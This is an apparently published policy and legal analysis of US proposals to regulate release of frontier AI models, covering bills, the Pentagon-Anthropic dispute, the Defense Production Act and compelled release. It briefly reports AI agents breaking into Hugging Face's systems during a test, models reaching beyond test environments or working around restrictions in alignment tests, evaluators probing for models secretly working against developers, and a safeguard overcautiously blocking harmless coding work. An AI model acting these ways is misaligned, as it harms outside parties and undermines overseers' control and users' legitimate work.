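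Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would write general regulations on safety plans and audits, and Congress could vote to disapprove them through the fast procedure in the Congressional Review Act. That procedure would almost certainly not cover an emergency order naming one developer, just as it did not cover the June directive.

### Two bills that keep more for Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give Congress control over which AI systems the law covers. Developers would have to put covered systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The law would initially cover systems trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after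 Congress passed a joint resolution.

Under this procedure, Congress would approve a general rule. This suits Congress better than voting on a named model, because members would be setting a rule for every developer rather than judging one company. If either chamber did nothing, the old definition would remain. That could become dangerous if engineers learned to build equally capable systems with much less computing, because those systems would be exempt from testing until Congress acted.

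The other bills divide this power differently. The FRONTIER Act starts from the same 10^26 figure and lets Commerce raise it by regulation but not lower it, so covering smaller models would require a new law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would update the act's definitions by rule every year and could broaden or narrow them. A compromise would let an agency extend coverage for 90 days while Congress considered the change, as the REINS Act does for urgent regulations.

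Bullock counts the Hawley-Blumenthal bill among the few federal proposals that are not timid. A bolder bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and pause the development of advanced AI until an agency has rules in place. Congress itself would make the largest decision, the ban, and only a new law could undo it.

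An agency would still have considerable power under that bill. Someone has to decide whether a system counts as superintelligence, preferably before a developer has finished building it. Under the pause, development stays frozen until the agency finishes its rules, which is the opposite of the default in the American AI Security Act. An administration hostile to AI could prolong the pause by working slowly, and a friendly one could end it quickly with weak rules. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, but such cases often take years.

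### Pressure from presidents and companies

The obvious objection is that agencies are not neutral. Presidents can direct them, and the companies they regulate can win them over, which political scientists call capture. The FRONTIER Act is quite exposed to presidential direction. It creates an under secretary for AI security, but the commerce secretary appoints that official, so the Senate would have no confirmation vote. The secretary must consult the under secretary before making a finding but can ignore the advice. The secretary can also choose the hearing officer who reviews a provisional order.

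Howard Lutnick, the present commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical about AI safety, as Bullock acknowledges. His department would license the auditors and issue the orders, and its record on chip exports adds to the worry. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and nobody has proved otherwise.

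The traditional answer is to move the decision to an independent commission. This may work less well than before because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal since 2020.

Supporters of general rules have a stronger argument when a president wrongly blocks a model. A judge can set aside an unlawful order even if the president objects, whereas Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A company in Anthropic's position therefore benefits more from a right to sue than from a right to lobby for a vote, provided the court can hear the case in time. That is a good reason to remove the FRONTIER Act's bar on court review of provisional orders.

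Courts are much less useful when an agency goes easy on a favoured company. Under the FRONTIER Act the secretary "may" issue an emergency order but does not have to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Someone who challenged the secretary's refusal to act against a newly released model would face the same presumption.

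Auditors are supposed to help with that problem by examining the company from the inside and reporting to Commerce, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each report. But developers would choose and pay the auditors, and the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Bullock thought only the threat of lawsuits deterred developers from hiring lax auditors in Illinois. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main threat to an auditor would be losing its licence, which Commerce would also decide.

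State governments could act where Commerce did not, because the July text lets state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the reporting and audit rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended, so even a weakly pursued federal lawsuit could keep states from proceeding. The same text also bars states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, without the three-year limit in the June draft.

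Trahan's November outline would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls "floor preemption". A lenient commerce secretary could then not set the limit for the whole country. But developers would face more than one set of rules, which Obernolte wanted to prevent when he began negotiating with her.

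## The case for leaving release to developers

Many opponents of the bills in Congress think that the company that built a model, rather than a regulator or Congress, should decide when to release it, and that ordinary law should deal with any harm afterwards. When AI executives warned in September that the technology was moving too fast, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that they "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

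Free-market analysts who favor leaving release to developers mostly worry about what a permission system would do to products and competition. Another argument, based on safety, is that politicians might push a company to release a model it considers dangerous.

### Thierer on minimum standards

In an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a federal standard would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He argued that companies would meet the standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

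That does happen in regulated industries, but the argument assumes that companies do more when there is no minimum. There was no federal minimum in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A minimum standard might have improved on that even if no company exceeded it.

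Thierer's main example of the harm from regulation is drones. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. He says drones deliver blood to remote African villages but that this would be illegal in America. The claim about illegality is too strong, because federal regulators have let companies fly medical samples at a North Carolina hospital since 2019. Chinese manufacturers also won much of the American market, where their customers had to follow the same flight rules as everyone else, so those rules can't fully explain China's dominance.

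Thierer's broader point about China is better. A US law could cover a Chinese service sold to Americans, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from launching at home or publishing weights for anyone to download. How much this matters depends on how long US developers have to wait. The 30-day review in the American AI Security Act would delay them far less than the years of approvals he describes for drones.

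### Loesel on political leverage

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, is more worried about how politicians would use power over AI releases. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that "government chokepoints expand if left unchecked". China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. It added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and regulators later withheld approval until a model's politics and safety both satisfied them. Loesel imagines an American agency that first asks for guardrails against cyberweapons and eventually asks a developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

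American courts would probably stop the worst of this under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But Loesel wrote in May, before Commerce obtained Anthropic's commitments in return for lifting the June order. Those commitments concerned security, not political opinions, but they show how much leverage an official has over a company waiting to sell its product.

Loesel would rather rely on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024. He likes a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for developers to share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. He says this would need no new legislation.

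That is doubtful, because testing is hardly voluntary while Commerce can threaten to use export controls. In a post quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the June action as an "escalation of government intervention". Preventing a repeat would require Congress to restrict Commerce's powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would partly do this, but the Act also includes audits and emergency orders that many people who want to leave release to developers would dislike.

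### Small developers and the cost of waiting

A new company may run out of money during a months-long wait for permission that a large company can survive. The newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, compares a shortage of approved assessors to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, which effectively bans new builders.

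The bridge example is invented, and the newsletter acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would require licensed assessors only for the very largest developers, so a small company would not have to wait for one. The objection is stronger against a rule that covers every model above some level of capability, regardless of who built it.

Some people on this side are open to some legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to push Congress towards lighter rules that still address the main concerns.

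### The freedom to refuse

The safety argument begins with the developer knowing more about the model than officials do. Its staff have watched the model during training and seen which safeguards failed, while an official may have had access to it for 30 days. David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, conceded in a September post to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and told them to slow down if their unreleased models scared them (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)).

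Politicians can have strong reasons to want a model released, such as requests from businesses in their districts or fear that China will get ahead. A company that gives in to this pressure can't recall published weights, whereas one that waits unnecessarily can usually release the model a month later. It therefore seems sensible to treat a developer's refusal to release a model as final.

Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview gradually, adding another 150 organisations by June 2, Fortune reported. If legislators had forced a public launch in April, attackers would have got the model at the same time as the people trying to repair vulnerable software.

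However, this argument supports a developer's freedom to withhold a model, but not to release one. An AI agency could work like the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market but doesn't oblige the manufacturer to sell a drug it approves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something close to this, even though his company has withheld a model itself. According to The Decoder, his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a system like aircraft inspection, with mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw models.

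The case for leaving releases to developers too depends on showing that official review makes it harder to hold a model back. It might, because investors could ask why a company isn't selling a model that an agency has cleared. Sacks also objects to an approval process that "supersedes product liability", and a company that could cite government approval in court would have less reason to be careful. Congress could deal with the liability problem by stating that approval is no defence to a lawsuit. Investor pressure would be harder to legislate away, though nobody has shown that it would be common.

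Developers may also know less than this argument assumes. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that as models get more powerful it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing" (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Developers would still know more than officials, but they could be wrong about whether a model is safe to release.

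### The White House accord

Supporters of self-regulation can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Each company agreed to four measures:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems
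- an internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding. The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a company that ignored it, because the agency can treat a broken public promise as deception, but the terms are vague enough that a breach would be hard to prove. The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

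The accord also leaves the release decision with the company. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. None of the four measures requires a company to delay a launch after a bad report, although the board committee is supposed to make sure the problems are fixed.

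The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

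### Outside evaluators

The pledges to host evaluators go further than the accord. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI named four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

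| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access to internal systems; can publish without approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
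| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks less independent, because Anthropic will pay for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

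The researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that Apollo can speak freely only with OpenAI staff the company has approved, and that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with inviting credible critics when nobody forced it to. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need the kind of permission Apollo needs to talk freely with staff.

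None of these evaluators can stop a release. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Sacks also distrusts the arrangement and calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The evaluators' influence will depend on what they publish and whether customers, courts or lawmakers act on it.

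### Rivals and investors

A company that withholds a model loses sales, and a competitor may release something similar anyway. In that case, withholding the model does not make anyone much safer.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic is preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares to the public and has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that these commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. If the figures are accurate, that is hard to dispute, because the company will need revenue from new models to meet its commitments.

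Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and have room to slow down. But even in a duopoly, each company has to worry about the other. They could agree to wait together, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over their alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A joint pause may therefore need legal protection from Congress, which Sacks opposes.

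A better reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back despite the competition. Sacks thinks this can be good business because customers avoid systems that behave unpredictably, which fits OpenAI's reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This commercial incentive is less reassuring when a model reliably obeys its users and helps them attack someone else. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public over that kind of risk, but released Fable 5 two months later with heavy safeguards.

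### Harm to outsiders

The people a model harms may have no relationship with its developer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran it. This happened before OpenAI had released the models involved, so keeping them from the public did not protect outsiders, and a vote in Congress on their release would have come too late.

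Thierer doubts that the government could have done better. He thinks officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use a shutdown power fast enough to stop an intrusion like this one. He may well be right about emergencies, but a law could also require precautions before a test begins.

Sacks relies on liability instead, warning companies that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. The threat of lawsuits is real. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI and cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 showing a loss of control. Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to others if the victims can trace the harm to the developer and it has enough money.

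They work much less well for the disasters that most of the bills address. No company could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and shareholders can lose only what they invested. Congress could require developers to carry insurance, which would make them pay for some of the risk in advance and still leave the release decision to them. Insurers would have to price catastrophes that have never happened, and they would probably cap their coverage.

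## Whether a law can force a developer to release a model

Liability and insurance rules would still let a developer withhold a model that Congress wanted released. Congress would have to compel the release, which is much harder than lifting a government ban.

When Commerce withdrew its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30, Anthropic did not have to switch the models back on. The same would have been true if Congress had voted to cancel the order. The override that the Center for American Progress suggests would also remove the government's restriction and let the developer decide whether to release the model. A law compelling release would take that decision away from the developer and make Congress responsible for a risk that the company tried to avoid.

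A lawmaker who wants to force a release could be asking for any of four things:

- **Public release.** The developer must offer the model to ordinary customers, normally from its own servers, where it can still monitor use.
- **Supply to the government.** The developer must sell access to agencies, perhaps ahead of other customers.
- **Removal of limits on use.** The developer must drop contract terms that forbid certain uses, or retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests.
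- **Handing over the weights.** The developer must give someone a copy that they can run and modify without its help.

The Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to force Anthropic to remove limits on use.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, according to the August ruling of the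 US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

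Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare noted that by then the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

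### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found that the government had not given the company a hearing first. She held that the statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open disagreement about contract terms. Under her ruling, the department can still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

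On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The relevant statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depended on what the company did, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malicious intent.

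The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This looks like weak evidence. Lin's ruling describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

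On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can still use it.

The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for forcing an unwilling company to supply a product. Neither court decided whether the government could force a company to do that.

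National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that, after the Washington ruling, agencies may be able to use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in their way. The government can therefore penalize companies for refusals that it has no power to overrule.

Congress had a chance to set its own rules in the annual defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have sped up the approval and deployment of AI models on military platforms (MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The bill the House passed in July would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Neither provision would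 settle whether a supplier may limit military uses. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members to limit the department's use of AI in the final bill.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks such limits would have prevented the confrontation, because Anthropic would have been more comfortable selling to a military that the law already restrained. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), he also carefully examines what Hegseth's other threat could have achieved.

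### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its main compulsory power, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other orders. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires. Officials use the priority power routinely, but they have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from cases such as medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

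The Act works best for supply to the government. If a developer already sells a model, officials can probably require the developer to serve them first on its usual terms.

An order to drop a contract's limits on use is harder to judge. The government would argue that it wants the same model on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that Claude without restrictions is a product it doesn't sell to anyone. Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

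An order to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act does not clearly let officials demand one. Courts are also reluctant to find vast powers in ambiguous statutes. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government was relying on an older and vaguer law than the Act. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. That probably overstates the threat, because the recorded demand concerned contract terms.

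Anthropic could not see what military users typed or switch off a model already installed on the department's systems. Dropping the contract terms would have required nothing from its engineers, but retraining the model would have required their skill and cooperation.

The Act is poorly suited to forcing a public release. The president might use it to direct a model to hospitals or power companies, because its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. But § 4511(b) restricts his power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Before using that power, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply.

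A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order. He notes that Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so any order under the Act after that would depend on a further extension.

Without a statute, the president has little legal basis for forcing a release. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even in wartime. Congress could pass a law that expressly covers AI models. This would remove the doubts about the Defense Production Act, but not the constitutional ones.

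### Contracts, patents and compulsory licences

Agencies can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts their terms, which could include providing a copy of the weights. The House and Senate defence bills take a related approach to repairing equipment. Both would make "government purpose rights" the default, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Such rights generally let the government and its contractors use a supplier's technical data for public purposes but not commercial ones. A repair rule probably would not cover model weights, and in any case a contract binds only a company that signs it.

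Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same section covers copyright. It protects the government from an injunction but does not require the owner to deliver anything. Developers protect unreleased weights mainly by keeping them secret, so permission to use a patent would not give officials the weights.

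A compulsory licence makes an owner let others use its intellectual property for a fee. US law has a few:

- Under 17 U.S.C. § 115, anyone may record their own version of a song, but only after the copyright owner has allowed a first recording to reach the public.
- Under the Clean Air Act, 42 U.S.C. § 7608, a court can order a company to license a patent that others need to meet pollution limits.
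- Courts can order a company that has broken antitrust law to share what it owns. In 2025 a federal judge told Google to give competitors some of its search data.

The song rule is the closest to AI policy, but it leaves the owner free to decide whether to release a song at all, and compelled release would remove that choice. A similar rule for models could stop a developer from denying a launched model to competitors, but it could not make the developer launch one. Antitrust law could compel release only after a violation, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court stressed that companies are generally free to refuse to deal with rivals. Congress could write a broader licence that required developers to deliver the weights, but that would be a new kind of obligation.

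### Compelled speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to express a message. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that schools could not make children salute the flag. A developer would argue that a model's answers reflect the developer's editorial choices, so an order to release or change the model forces the developer to speak.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) somewhat supports that argument. The Court treated some social media platforms' selection of posts as protected expression, but several justices doubted that the principle extends to every algorithm. Lower courts have treated computer code as speech while allowing more regulation of what it does, so a cyberattack tool can be regulated even though it is written in code.

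To defend such a law, the government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had challenged a statute that required them to give military recruiters the same access as other employers or risk losing federal funds. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the statute regulated what schools did, not what they said. An order to sell the government an existing model on ordinary terms looks similar, and an order to hand over weights in confidence probably does too.

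A developer would have its strongest case against an order to retrain its model. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. An order from Congress to make a model express particular views would closely resemble that case, but a court might view removing a model's refusal to control weapons as a change to its function rather than its speech. A developer would also have a good claim if Congress ordered the release to punish the company for its public statements, as Judge Lin's ruling shows.

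### Compensation under the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually award the owner payment afterwards rather than stop the taking, so the clause makes it expensive for the government to compel release but doesn't prevent it.

Model weights probably qualify as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that secret data a company had given regulators about its pesticides was property. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure, because the company had then accepted that condition in return for permission to sell a dangerous product.

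Congress might therefore try to make access to the weights a condition of selling future models. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that approach. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and argued that they could avoid this by not selling raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins was not a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. It also said that raisins, unlike the pesticides in *Monsanto*, were "a healthy snack". A frontier model that can find software vulnerabilities seems closer to a pesticide. But *Monsanto* concerned safety data, and a court might not extend its reasoning to let Congress demand the whole product.

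If the government published a model's weights, it would destroy the developer's trade secret and owe the developer the secret's market value. A court would struggle to set that value for an unreleased model, because the developer could cite billions of dollars in expected sales even though it had said the model was unfit to sell.

An order to offer access from the developer's own servers takes less from the developer than an order to release the model itself. Regulated railways and utilities have long had to serve the public, but they can charge for it. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission* (1920), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a company keep running a railway at a loss. Congress would have to let the developer charge enough to cover its costs, including the costs of monitoring a model it distrusts.

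### An order to release a shelved model

Suppose a developer finishes a model but shelves it because the model worked around its restrictions in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. (OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason.) Suppose Congress then enacts a joint resolution ordering the developer to offer the model to the public within 30 days at a reasonable price.

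| Part of the release | What the statute could command | What it could not make happen |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Keep the weights and give officials the test results | A full account of faults that nobody tested for |
| Access | Offer a named version by a fixed date | A service as useful as the developer could have built |
| Safeguards | Meet a stated standard before launch | A repair that engineers do not know how to make |
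| Staff | Fine the company or hold its executives in contempt | Willing work from engineers who would rather resign |
| Weights | Deliver or publish a copy | The return of every copy if the release goes wrong |

The developer could obey the order but defeat its purpose by adding a filter that blocked most difficult requests, or by limiting each customer to a few questions a day. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, its new safeguard also blocked some harmless coding work, so a judge could not assume that an overcautious filter showed bad faith. Congress could specify how well the service had to perform, but it would then be designing a product, and a court would have to decide whether each change to the model was a repair or an evasion.

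Congress also could not force the necessary staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. If the engineers who understood the fault resigned, the company might have to launch the model with less ability to contain it.

Handing over the weights would require much less cooperation. Congress could order the developer to deliver a copy to a government laboratory, and officials could check that it ran. The government would still need powerful computers and staff who could operate the model safely. If the government then released the model, the developer would no longer control the safeguards, and the government would in effect have made the release decision.

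### Who would answer for the harm

If someone then used the released model to help shut down a hospital, the victims would probably sue the developer. The developer's test results would show that it knew about the danger. The developer would reply that federal law had required the release. That defense should defeat a claim about the decision to launch, but perhaps not a claim that the developer had designed the model badly or monitored it carelessly.

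The Defense Production Act gives companies stronger protection. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, a company is not liable for damage that results from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppliers of military equipment can also rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects them if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. Neither rule would clearly cover a public release under a separate resolution.

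In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against lawsuits but does not oblige the government to cover their losses. During the Vietnam War, the government had used the Act to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange. Veterans later sued, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their share, and the Court rejected their claim.

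Victims would have trouble suing the officials or legislators instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the government, excludes claims based on policy choices (28 U.S.C. § 2680(a)). The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their votes. If the resolution gave the developer immunity and provided nothing else, people hurt by the model might have nobody to sue.

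Congress faced a similar problem in 1976, when it wanted a national vaccination campaign against swine flu and insurers would not cover the manufacturers. It passed a law that made the federal government the defendant for injury claims, instead of ordering the companies to supply the vaccine at their own risk. The government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. A law forcing a developer to release an AI model could assign liability in the same way. Members would then have to vote on whether the government should bear the cost of a disaster, as well as on whether the model should be released.

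## Whether Congress uses the powers of review it has

Congress already has special procedures for cancelling several kinds of executive decision, including arms sales, regulations and states of emergency, but it has seldom completed them. The table shows the record of the procedures most similar to overriding a decision about an AI model.

| Decision under review | If Congress does nothing | Decisions so far | Overturned |
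|---|---|---|---|
| Major arms sales, since 1974 | The sale goes ahead | No full count, but about 300 resolutions against them | None |
| Agency rules, since 1996 | The rule stands | Roughly 3,000 or more a year | 43 |
| National emergencies, since 1976 | The emergency continues | More than 80 | 1 |
| Lists of military bases to close, 1988 to 2005 | The bases close | 5 | None |
| A state's objection to a nuclear waste site, since 1982 | The objection stands | 1 | 1 |

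Congress designed the base-closure procedure to make closures hard to stop. Under the other procedures, it has blocked actions only when the president was willing to sign the disapproval.

### Arms sales

Officials must notify Congress of a major arms sale 30 days before they complete it, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or one of five other close allies. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) reports that Congress has never blocked a sale this way.

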